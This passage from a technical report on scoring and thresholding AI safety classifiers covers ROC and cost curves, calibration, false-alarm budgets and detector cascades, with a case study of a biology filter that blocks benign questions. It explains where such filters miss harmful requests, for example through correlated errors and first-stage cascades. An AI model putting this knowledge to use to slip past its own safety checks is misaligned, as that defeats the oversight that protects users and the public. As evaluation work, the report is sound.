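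Hand and Anagnostopoulos limit the charge that AUC is incoherent to decisions that depend only on an item's own score. The charge doesn't apply to a team that reads the 500 highest-scoring requests each day, because whether a request makes the list depends on the other requests' scores. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for such cases when the size of the list is unknown or varies. But if the list is always a tiny share of traffic, most of the area under the curve still comes from false positive rates that the team will never reach.

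### Catch rate at a fixed false positive rate

Reporting the catch rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, avoids the irrelevant part of the curve. This treats false alarms as harmless up to the limit and unacceptable beyond it. The calculation doesn't use prevalence, but the developer needs to know the prevalence to understand what the limit means in practice. At 0.1% prevalence, a 1% limit allows about ten false alarms for every harmful request.

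The limit on the false positive rate doesn't correspond to a single cost ratio either. At 0.1% prevalence, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would be best for the first of the crossing detectors if a miss were 70 times as bad as a false alarm, and for the second if it were 134 times as bad. A milder version of Hand's objection therefore applies here. Still, a developer with a firm limit on false alarms can use the result directly.

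*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) shows how much an F1 score can leave out. The paper presents ResponseGuard, which gives a probability of harm without writing out any reasoning, and compares it with a larger guard that reasons first. Their F1 scores, averaged with more weight on larger datasets, are almost equal on harmful answers, at 77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for the reasoning guard. On harmful requests, the reasoning guard leads by 78.7 to 75.9.

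However, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores are practically zero or one. At a false positive rate of 1%, it keeps only about a tenth of its catch rate. This can happen when a guard gives all its flags the same score, because no threshold can then separate the correct flags from the false ones. If such a guard flags 10% of harmless items, the only way to reach a false positive rate of 1% is to drop nine flags in ten at random, which also loses nine catches in ten. Na cites a 2025 study by Chegini and colleagues that found a similar loss in other reasoning models.

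Na doesn't give ResponseGuard's catch rate at 1%, so the comparison at that limit is incomplete. ResponseGuard's scores are more spread out and closer to true probabilities, which leaves room to adjust the threshold but doesn't guarantee a good result at a limit that strict. In another test, ResponseGuard checked answers after each sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, which Na chose for early interception, it stopped 95% of the harmful answers early but also interrupted 28.5% of the harmless ones. Few products could tolerate that many interruptions.

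### Showing the cost at every ratio

Instead of choosing one cost ratio, a paper can plot the results for all of them. Drummond and Holte's *cost curves*, which Flach and colleagues describe, do this with straight lines. Let w = λ/(1 + λ), which runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses do. The normalised cost of an operating point is

$$(1-w)f+wm$$

Each operating point becomes a line from its false positive rate f on the left to its miss rate m on the right. The lowest line at each w belongs to the option with the lowest cost, and lines cross where two options cost the same. When the options include using no filter and flagging everything, A has the lowest line at 0.1% prevalence for cost ratios from 1.4 to 36, and B has it from 36 to about 19,800. A detector inside the convex hull never has the lowest line. The average height of a single line is (f + m)/2, which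 equals one minus the balanced accuracy.

Medical researchers more often use *decision curves*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. These plot the *net benefit* of acting whenever the probability of harm exceeds τ:

$$\text{net benefit}=\pi t-(1-\pi)f\,\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The first term counts catches. The second subtracts false alarms, converted to equivalent catches using the cost ratio the threshold implies, (1 − τ)/τ. For a million requests at 0.1% prevalence, this gives the following.

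| Act above | Cost ratio | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 690 | 849 |
| 5% | 19 | 647 | 424 |
| 10% | 9 | 589 | −160 |

Net benefit turns negative once τ exceeds the detector's precision, which is 8.7% for B. Running no filter has a net benefit of zero, so B is worse than no filter for someone whose τ is 10%. At any one cost ratio, net benefit and expected cost rank detectors identically, but net benefit is easier to grasp because "equivalent to 849 catches and no false alarms" is clearer than a weighted error rate.

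### Averaging over plausible costs

Hand's alternative to AUC, the *H-measure*, also averages the lowest achievable cost over c, but uses the same distribution of c for every detector. It rescales the result so that a perfect detector gets 1 and a detector that does no better than ignoring the scores gets 0. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) describes the H-measure as extending a cost-based score from a known c to an uncertain one.

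The analyst has to choose the distribution. Hand first proposed Beta(2,2) as the default, which is symmetric around equal costs. It puts only about 0.03% of its weight on cost ratios above 99, the range that applies to a filter against serious harm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later suggested Beta(1 + π, 2 − π), which peaks at c = π. At 0.1% prevalence the peak is at a cost ratio of 999, but the distribution is so wide that half of its weight is on ratios below about 2.4 and only 2% is on ratios above 99.

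They also suggest that people with their own rough estimate c̃ use Beta((k − 2)c̃ + 1, (k − 2)(1 − c̃) + 1), with a larger k for more confidence. A developer who thinks a miss is about 99 times as bad as a false alarm could take c̃ = 0.01 and k = 1,000, which puts about 90% of the weight on ratios between 58 and 161. With the default k of 3, that estimate would have little influence.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. It is twice the expected cost when c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a harmless item with stated probability p, the cost is c when c is below p and zero otherwise, which averages p²/2, half of the squared error. For a harmful item, the average is likewise (1 − p)²/2. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two in their theorem, which doesn't affect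 any ranking. Because all values of c count equally, half of the weight goes to cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and 1% to cases where a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

If A and B state the true probability of harm with each verdict, their Brier scores at 0.1% prevalence are 0.00071 and 0.00092, where lower is better. Stating 0.1% for every request scores 0.00100. B therefore looks barely more useful than no detector, but its expected cost would be roughly half of A's if a miss were as bad as 100 false alarms. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* similarly warns that two sets of judgments with equal resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that measures how well judgments separate the two classes.

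*Log loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. It puts equal weight on equal multiples of the cost ratio, so ratios from 10 to 100 count as much as ratios from 100 to 1,000. This suits a developer who is unsure of even the ratio's order of magnitude, but the score becomes infinite if the classifier gives a single harmful item a zero probability of being harmful.

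Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over values of c that somebody could defend. Their bounded Brier score moves every stated probability below a lower limit a up to a, and every one above an upper limit b down to b. It then subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same change. With the factor of two restored, the average cost is

$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\left[\overline{(y-s')^2}-\overline{(y-y')^2}\right]$$

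where y is the outcome, s′ and y′ are the stated probability and the outcome after the change, and the bars are averages over items. For cost ratios between 49 and 199, the limits are 0.5% and 2%. The average cost per million requests is then 309 for A and 174 for B, the reverse of their order on the full Brier score.

The same reversal occurs in the paper's medical example. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen, and suggested thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model for thresholds near 2%. It had the worst full Brier score of the four models tested, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best bounded score within the disputed range, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

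Both versions of the Brier score penalise a detector that ranks items well but assigns them the wrong probabilities. Lek and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard, even though Qwen3Guard had the larger area under its precision-recall curve.

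## Setting the threshold from deployment costs

After choosing a detector, a developer still has to set its threshold. They can do this with the same costs and prevalence they used to rank detectors, as long as they can convert the detector's scores into probabilities of harm.

### The probability at which flagging pays

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it costs c<sub>F</sub> if it is harmless, which averages (1 − p)c<sub>F</sub>. Passing it costs c<sub>M</sub> if it is harmful, which averages pc<sub>M</sub>. Flagging is cheaper when the second amount is larger, which means when

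$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M} = \frac{1}{1+\text{cost ratio}}$$

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is a 1/1,001 (about 0.1%) probability that the request is harmful, so the developer should flag even some requests that are almost certainly harmless.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the rule to security analysts who decide which warnings of a network attack to investigate. They count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a wasted investigation, so the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. In a simulation without human analysts, they compare this with a policy of investigating only alerts with a probability above 70%, and report that the weighted total of errors falls by orders of magnitude. But they recalibrated the probabilities for the low-threshold policy only, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop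 came from the threshold. Under a further safety rule, analysts investigate any alert between 45% and 55%, even one below the threshold, but this never changes a decision when the threshold is 9.1%, because those alerts are already above it.

The system could pass flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. A false alarm might then do a fifth as much damage as a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer. The cost ratio would rise to 5,000 and the threshold would fall to 0.02%. This assumes that the weaker model is no use to an attacker. If it gave 80% of the help that the stronger one gives, a flag would prevent only a fifth of the harm, and the threshold would go back up to 0.1%.

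A developer can use both refusal and redirection. Suppose the loss is 1 for refusing a harmless request, 0.2 for redirecting one, and 1,000 for allowing a harmful one, and that redirecting a harmful request leaves a tenth of the harm. The policy with the lowest expected loss allows requests with up to a 0.022% probability of being harmful, redirects those between 0.022% and 0.79%, and refuses those above 0.79%.

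The error rates that follow from the rule depend on the detector. The next table assumes a prevalence of 0.1% and uses the first of the two detectors with crossing ROC curves. Its scores follow N(0,1) for harmless items and N(2,1) for harmful ones. Once an item has been scored, the odds that it is harmful are its prior odds multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio. The best threshold is therefore the score at which the likelihood ratio equals 1/λ, where λ is the miss weight.

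| Cost ratio | Flag above a probability of | Score threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.19 | 42% | 3.6% |

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the threshold is almost equal to the prevalence, so the developer should flag every request that is more likely than average to be harmful. At a ratio of 5,000, this detector flags 42% of harmless requests. If the developer finds that unreasonable, they either don't believe the cost ratio or need a better detector.

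### From a score to a probability

The rule works only on true probabilities, and a detector's score is usually something else. Developers often train and calibrate detectors on data in which half of the items are harmful. A score of 0.9 may be correct there, meaning that 90% of the items with that score are harmful, and still be wildly wrong for real traffic. The correction is to multiply the odds:

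$$\text{odds in traffic} = \text{odds from score}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{traffic}}/(1-\pi_{\text{traffic}})}{\pi_{\text{data}}/(1-\pi_{\text{data}})}$$

A score of 0.9, calibrated on data that is half harmful, means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. If only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the prior odds are 1/999 instead of 1. The same score then means odds of 9/999, a probability of about 0.9%.

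| Score on half-harmful data | At 8% prevalence | At 0.23% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.23% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 19% | 9.0% |

If a developer works out a threshold of 0.1% and applies it to the balanced score without the correction, the example detector flags 99.3% of harmless requests. The right threshold on the balanced score is 1/(1 + λ). At 0.1% prevalence, that is 0.91 for a cost ratio of 100, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.17 for 5,000. The common default of 0.5 is therefore about right at this prevalence only if the cost ratio is near 1,000, and few of the people who use the default have chosen that ratio.

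The formula assumes that traffic contains the same kinds of harmless and harmful items as the calibration data, in different proportions. This assumption fails when the harmless test items are unusually suspicious, as some of Hu's are. If ordinary harmless requests score 0.9 only a tenth as often as the harmless test items do, a request with that score has about an 8% chance of being harmful, rather than the 0.9% the formula gives.

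A developer can avoid this assumption by labelling real traffic, but low thresholds make that expensive. To check a stated 0.02% probability of harm, they would have to label about 50,000 requests given that probability to find ten harmful ones.

Prevalence also varies between users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the company is working on reducing false positives, partly by considering "trust signals". In the formula, such a signal changes the odds before anyone reads the request. If harmful requests are 100 times rarer among verified laboratories than among users in general, the request's probability of being harmful falls from 0.9% to 0.009% when it comes from such a laboratory, which is below even the 0.02% threshold.

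### Overconfident scores

A detector can also be wrong on its own calibration data, most often by being too sure of itself. *Temperature scaling* corrects this with a single number T. It takes the logarithm of the odds, z = ln[p/(1 − p)], and divides it by T:

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled data. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.91, 0.9 falls to 0.75 and 0.1 rises to 0.25.

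Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which doesn't change how items rank, so the ROC curve stays the same. A developer who sets the threshold from measured error rates therefore gains nothing from it, but scaling matters when the threshold comes from costs. If a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, the threshold is 0.5%. A balanced score of 0.9 seems to mean a probability of 0.9% in traffic, so the system flags the request. If the detector is overconfident and needs T = 2, the score should have been 0.75, the probability in traffic is 0.3%, and the request should pass.

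Temperature scaling can't replace the prevalence correction, because it leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 whatever T is. The order of the two steps also matters, because correcting the same score for prevalence before dividing by T gives 8.7% instead of 0.3%. A single T also can't fix a detector that is overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about slang.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression are more flexible. Platt scaling multiplies z by one fitted number and adds another, so it can correct for overconfidence and prevalence together if the labelled data has the same mix as the traffic. Isotonic regression fits any rising step function. It never reverses the order of two items, though it may give them the same probability. Chowdhury and Tanvir use a Platt-style correction for one of their two detectors and isotonic regression for the other.

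### A fixed budget for false alarms

Many developers cap the false positive rate and catch as much as they can within that cap, without estimating costs. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson took this approach, and their 1933 lemma is the basis for the earlier result about flagging the highest likelihood ratios first. The cost rule flags cases in the same order and differs only in where it stops, so every cap corresponds to some cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The table gives that cost for the example detector, measured in false alarms.

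| Budget (false positive rate) | Catch rate | Implied price at 0.1% prevalence | At 0.01% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 15 | 153 |
| 1% | 37% | 70 | 705 |
| 5% | 64% | 275 | 2,753 |

As with balanced accuracy, when harm becomes ten times rarer, the threshold implies accepting ten times as many false alarms to catch one more harmful case. To keep that number at 70, a company with a budget of 1% would have to cut the budget to about 0.025%. During a wave of attacks, it would have to raise the budget, which isn't possible with a fixed cap.

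There are still good reasons to prefer a false positive budget. Measuring a false positive rate takes only harmless requests, which are plentiful, while the cost rule needs a prevalence, a calibrated score and an estimate of the harm from disasters that nobody has seen. Customers can check a promise about false alarms for themselves. People who would never agree on how bad a catastrophe would be may well agree that a chatbot shouldn't refuse one ordinary question in twenty. And if users tolerate rare interruptions but leave when they become frequent, a cap describes the damage better than assuming that every false alarm does the same harm.

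A threshold that limits the average error rate can still allow a higher error rate on ambiguous cases. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software that watches gallbladder operations and confirms, before the surgeon places the first clip, that the anatomy is clearly exposed. The dangerous error here is a false positive, in which the software confirms an inadequate view. The usual method sets the threshold so that, on average, the software wrongly confirms at most 10% of inadequate videos. On the test videos, it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 "disputed" ones (21%), which one of three experts had accepted and the other two had not. The sample is small, but Xiang and colleagues also prove, under a model of how expert panels vote, that the rule with the highest sensitivity at a fixed average limit makes the most errors on disputed cases. Applying the 10% limit separately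 to disputed videos reduced the wrong confirmations to 2 of 39, but it also reduced the share of adequate videos that the software confirmed in time from 35% to 10%.

A content filter with a limit only on its average false alarm rate will likewise concentrate its false alarms on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If biology questions make up 3% of harmless traffic, a filter can block all of them and stay within a 5% limit. Separate limits for separate groups would prevent this but need more data. By the formula Xiang and colleagues give, certifying a 10% limit for one group with 90% confidence takes at least 22 cases. Certifying a 0.1% limit takes 2,302 harmless requests from that group with no false alarms.

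### A limit on human review

When people review the flags, their time may limit how many they can check. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe fatigue among security analysts, and *ScopeJudge* warns of the same problem, so it makes sense to send reviewers only as many items as they can handle, starting with the highest scores.

A limit on review capacity also implies how bad a miss is compared with a wasted review. Suppose reviewers can read 5,000 of a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. With a score threshold of about 2.6, the example detector flags 5,000 requests, including 276 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The lowest-scoring flagged request has a 2.4% chance of being harmful, so the limit implies that a miss is as bad as about 41 wasted reviews. Economists call this a shadow price. If the company believes a miss is as bad as 1,000 wasted reviews, one more review is worth about 24 times what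 it costs.

If traffic doubles and the staff doesn't, the threshold rises, the miss rate goes from 72% to 80%, and the implied price drops to about 26, even though nobody at the company has decided that misses matter less. A firm that can't hire quickly is still right to follow its limit in the meantime, because people would read a longer queue badly.

### When a stricter policy changes what counts as harmful

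So far, a stricter developer has meant one that gives more weight to a miss. A platform can also be stricter by forbidding more content. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X, which allows labelled adult content made with consent, and some Reddit communities, which restrict sexual content. Flagging such a post would be a false alarm on X but correct in those communities.

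The FlexBench benchmark has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers, each with one of five severity levels. Half are benign, and the rest are split equally among low, moderate, high and extreme. Three policies set the threshold at different severity levels. In the table below, the last two columns describe a hypothetical detector that flags exactly the items of moderate severity or worse.

| Policy | Harmful from | Share harmful | F1 if everything is flagged | False positive rate | Miss rate |
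|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | low | 50% | 66.7 | 0% | 25% |
| Moderate | moderate | 37.5% | 54.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Loose | high | 25% | 40.0 | 16.7% | 0% |

The imaginary detector's flags are the same in all three rows. Moving the threshold to suit a new policy works only if the score rises with severity, and a detector trained on yes-or-no labels may give a mild insult and a bomb recipe equally high scores. Ding and colleagues therefore trained FlexGuard to give a severity score from 0 to 100. A larger language model scored the training examples against a written rubric, and the researchers adjusted those scores to fall within 0–40 for items already labelled safe and 40–100 for items labelled unsafe. A deployer can flag items that score at least 20 under the strict policy, 40 under the moderate one and 60 under the loose one, or pick the threshold with the best F1 on a small labelled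 sample.

With thresholds chosen by F1, FlexGuard averages 81.8 on prompts across the three policies, with a low of 78.3. The next best average is 77.3, from the language model Doubao-1.8. The guard model Qwen3Guard scores 83.0 under the strict policy and 67.1 under the loose one, which the researchers present as a sign of brittleness. Some of that drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of prompts that count as harmful, which differs between policies. A detector that kept both its false positive rate and its miss rate at 17% would score 83 on the strict mix and 71 on the loose one. FlexGuard's lead under the loose policy is better evidence than Qwen3Guard's drop, because both models face the same mix there.

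The results also show the danger of tuning a threshold to F1. Llama Guard 3 scores exactly 66.67 on both prompts and answers under the strict policy. WildGuard scores 66.67 on answers under the strict policy and 54.55 under the moderate one. A filter that flags everything would get the same scores, so the tuning almost certainly picked thresholds that flag everything. Few deployers would want such a filter, and an explicit penalty for false alarms might have ruled those thresholds out.

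Severity also differs from the probability of harm, so the threshold rule doesn't apply to FlexGuard's score. Suppose one request is certainly a mild insult, with a cost of 10, and another has a 1% chance of being part of a weapons plot, with a cost of 100,000, but is otherwise benign. The second request has an expected cost of 1,000, a hundred times that of the insult. Using the middle of each severity band, the insult scores 30 and the second request averages about 11, so a threshold of 20 flags the insult and passes the possible plot. For rare disasters, a developer needs the probability and cost of each severity level.

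Some products let deployers change both the definition and the threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a filter that accepts a list of forbidden categories and a threshold with every request, so a bank can look for leaked data while a fiction site switches off the political category. The paper suggests thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 but does not derive them from costs. If the scores are right for data that is half harmful, and the prevalence in deployment is 0.1%, these thresholds correspond to cost ratios of about 2,300, 1,000 and 430. A deployer whose ratio is 50 or 50,000 would need a threshold far outside the suggested range.

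### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Less than three months earlier, it had limited a model of the same class to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 has extra classifiers but is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use.

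Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains the concern about biology. In one exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and two of the three generalist teams did better than all three teams with specialists. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace most world-class experts but could probably speed up a well-resourced team working on a new biological weapon.

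Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In its apps, blocked requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The system card states that Anthropic prioritised robustness and coverage to launch sooner and would improve precision afterwards. In August, Anthropic defended the choice by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The relevant comparison is therefore between a very broad filter and no release, which would have withheld the model from everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

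Such a policy could be reasonable under the threshold rule. Suppose that 85% of biology requests are everyday questions, of which one in 10 million is harmful, and 15% look like research, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Suppose also that missing a harmful request is as bad as redirecting 20,000 requests, which puts the threshold at a 0.005% probability of harm. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, every biology request has about a 0.015% probability of being harmful, and the developer should redirect them all. If a better classifier can separate the groups, the everyday questions fall far below the threshold and pass. The developer then redirects 85% fewer requests and misses fewer than one in 1,000 harmful ones, without changing how it weighs misses against redirected requests. These figures are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the real ones.

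How much false alarms harmed users depended largely on what happened after a flag. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic's assurance that Opus should give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests blocked on Fable 5, including most biology questions. Exam results partly support this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. It scored 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure. A perfect score without the filter would have been only 6.8 points above the fallback result, so on this exam, redirecting questions lowered the score by less than a sixth as much as refusing them did.

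Developers who used the model through its API got a refusal instead of the milder response, unless they had set up a fallback. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test, sent 120 harmless multiple-choice questions through Claude Code's command line, where each block appeared as an error that could halt a larger automated job.

| Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
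| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, which the test emphasises, but a gap of four questions in fifteen could be chance. Fable 5's overall block rate of 36% reflects the test's mix of subjects and is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary traffic. The near-total block on school biology is clear even in so small a sample, and it matches Anthropic's own description.

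Fallbacks were much less common across all traffic. *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Trust-Based AI Access* reports Anthropic's figure that fallbacks of every kind occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. A biology teacher could see them much more often than that average suggests, and a programmer much less often.

In July, NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints from users whose questions about caterpillars, mitochondria and cancer research had triggered the filter. Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. People also resented that the system treated a school question as suspicious, a problem that a better fallback model wouldn't fix. The evidence comes from screenshots on social media, so it doesn't show how common this was.

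Since the August update, which cut fallbacks by 85%, everyday health and teaching questions mostly pass, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Users in those fields lose more than the exam results show, because the difference between the two models is largest in the work they want to do.

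The fall in fallbacks doesn't show whether the update let more harmful requests through. With the invented figures above, a million biology requests contain about 150 harmful ones, and the new classifier redirects 150,000. If it caught only 50 of the harmful requests instead of all 150, the number of fallbacks would change by less than 0.1%. The launch version blocked nearly everything that looked like biology, so it can have missed few harmful requests except disguised ones. The new version's miss rate on openly biological requests is therefore unlikely to be lower, but how much it rose is unknown.

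The August announcement gives no miss rates. The system card's table of contents lists robustness tests of the cybersecurity safeguards, including a bug bounty and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but no matching section for the biology classifier. Anthropic's help page for Opus 5.5, which has similar biology classifiers, lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September, but also gives no figures. Anthropic cites this ranking to explain why it charges users for biology requests that the system blocks before any answer begins. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but it also applies to harmless users whose requests are blocked.

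A low false positive rate also depends on what Anthropic counts as false. The August announcement defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope, and the company rewrote that scope before retraining. Blocking a question about giraffes and natural selection may have been correct under the launch rules, but it is a false positive under the new ones, and letting the question through no longer counts as a miss. Error rates from before and after the change are comparable only if they come from running both versions on the same requests with the same labels.

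Anthropic could settle the matter by raising the launch classifier's threshold until it produced as few fallbacks as the new classifier, then reporting how many requests each missed from a fixed set of harmful and dual-use requests. This would not require publishing any dangerous prompts.

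## Combining detectors in stages

A developer who can't choose between detectors A and B could run both. The system might then flag a request only if both detectors flag it, or flag it if either one does. The rule affects the error rates and how much traffic the second detector has to process.

### Both must flag, or either may

Suppose first that the detectors' errors are independent. Among harmless requests, a flag from A then says nothing about whether B will flag too, and the same holds among harmful ones. If both must flag, a false alarm takes two false alarms at once and a catch takes two catches:

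$$f=f_1f_2,\qquad m=1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$$

If either may flag, a miss takes two misses:

$$f=1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2),\qquad m=m_1m_2$$

The counts below are for a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful.

| Rule | False positive rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 0.001% | 33.5% | 10 | 335 |
| A alone | 0.1% | 30% | 999 | 300 |
| B alone | 1% | 5% | 9,990 | 50 |
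| Either may flag | 1.099% | 1.5% | 10,979 | 15 |

Requiring B to confirm A's flags removes 99% of A's false alarms and adds 35 misses. Letting A add to B's flags removes 35 of B's 50 misses and adds 989 false alarms.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer security, explains the gain from confirmation through likelihood ratios, which multiply when errors are independent. Flags from both A and B give a ratio of 700 × 95, or 66,500. If A flags and B doesn't, the ratio is 700 × 0.05/0.99, or about 35. If B flags and A doesn't, it is 95 × 0.30/0.999, or about 29. A lone flag from A is therefore slightly better evidence than a lone flag from B, so when both detectors are running, it never makes sense to act on the second while ignoring the first. At 0.1% prevalence, the best rule is to require both flags when a miss is as bad as fewer than 28 false alarms, to follow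 A between 28 and 35, and to act on either flag above 35.

### When the detectors make the same mistakes

Two detectors often find the same items confusing. Write o<sub>f</sub> for the share of harmless items that both flag and o<sub>m</sub> for the share of harmful items that both miss. Then, whatever the correlation,

$$\text{both must flag: } f=o_f,\quad m=m_1+m_2-o_m$$

$$\text{either may flag: } f=f_1+f_2-o_f,\quad m=o_m$$

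More overlap between the detectors' errors increases the error each rule was meant to reduce and slightly decreases the other. The table shows A and B when their errors are independent, when their verdicts have a correlation of 0.1 in each class, and when their errors overlap as much as their error rates allow.

| Overlap | Both must flag: false positives, misses | Either may flag: false positives, misses |
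|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001%, 33.5% | 1.10%, 1.5% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 0.032%, 32.5% | 1.07%, 2.5% |
| Complete | 0.1%, 30% | 1%, 5% |

A correlation of 0.1 multiplies the false positive rate of the "both" rule by more than 30, though it would look negligible in most studies. With complete overlap, as when A is B with a higher threshold, the "both" rule is equivalent to A and the "either" rule is equivalent to B.

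*Agentic Security* warns that a scorer and a judge built from one model with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, and calls such a pair "one detector with extra latency". That description is too strong as a general rule, as the figures for Claude Code's auto mode will show, but a developer should still measure o<sub>f</sub> and o<sub>m</sub> on labelled items before multiplying error rates.

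A second check can also be too strict to be worth adding. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied requests that come with an image. On one benchmark, a probe on a small model's internal states caught 89% of the unsafe requests with a false positive rate of 2.6%. When a second pass with safety instructions also had to flag a request, the false positive rate fell to zero and the catch rate to 30%. Their limit on false positives was 5%, which the probe alone met while catching about three times as many unsafe requests. At 0.1% prevalence, the second check would be worth adding only if a miss were no worse than about 43 false alarms.

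The second detector only has to read items whose outcome it could change. If both detectors must flag an item, the second reads only the items that the first flagged. If a flag from either is enough, the second reads the items that the first passed, which is nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier version of their code calculated the second detector's workload as if both had to flag an item, but counted detections as if a flag from either was enough.

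### Letting the cheap detector settle the clear cases

A *cascade* can also use two thresholds on the score from its first detector, which takes less compute than the second. It passes items below the lower threshold, flags items above the upper one, and lets the second detector decide the rest.

With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.80, the first detector correctly classifies eleven of the twenty invented items from the start of this report, because six harmless items score below 0.25 and five harmful ones score above 0.80. It sends the other nine, four harmless and five harmful, to the second detector. If the second detector gets one of each wrong, the system has one false alarm and one miss. No single threshold on the first detector does as well. A threshold of 0.50 gives two false alarms and one miss, and 0.65 gives one false alarm and three misses.

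*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), which applies the method to database queries, treats the expensive model as always right. Raising the upper threshold then reduces false positives, lowering the lower one reduces misses, and either change sends more items to the expensive model. If the second detector makes errors too, the thresholds depend on those errors. Let a false alarm cost 1, a miss C and a second check k, and let the second detector have error rates f<sub>2</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> on the items it receives. For an item with probability p of being harmful, the expected costs are

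$$\text{pass: } pC,\qquad \text{flag: } 1-p,\qquad \text{send on: } k+(1-p)f_2+p\,m_2C$$

Sending the item on is the cheapest of the three when

$$\frac{k+f_2}{C(1-m_2)+f_2}\;<\;p\;<\;\frac{1-f_2-k}{1-f_2+m_2C}$$

Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, a second check is a thousandth as bad as a false alarm, and the second detector has B's error rates. The cascade should then pass items with less than a 0.0012% probability of being harmful, send those up to 1.9% to the second detector, and flag the rest. Items just above the upper limit should be flagged without a second check, even though about 98% of them are harmless, because the second detector would miss 5% of the harmful ones. If a check is instead a tenth as bad as a false alarm, the lower limit rises to 0.012% and the upper one falls to 1.7%.

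The calculation assumes that the second detector does equally well on everything it receives. In practice, items that the first detector misclassifies may be hard for the second one too.

The second stage, however capable, cannot catch anything the first stage misses. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this with software that looks for pop-ups covering a web page. When the first stage halved the traffic to the main model, it discarded roughly a third of the real pop-ups, so the paper recommends running the main model on every page.

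*Escalate or Close* (2026) shows how much detection depends on the choice of first stage. The paper tested Jev, a model that flags web requests that may be attacks. Each of three lightweight first stages forwarded the fifth of traffic it ranked most suspicious. The table gives the share of "traversal" attacks (attempts to reach files outside the permitted folders) that each system escalated. The trained detectors' training data contained no traversal attacks.

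| First stage | Traversal attacks escalated |
|---|---|
| None (Jev reads everything) | 99% |
| Rule set, built without attack data | 97% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| N-gram model, based on short sequences of text | 19% |

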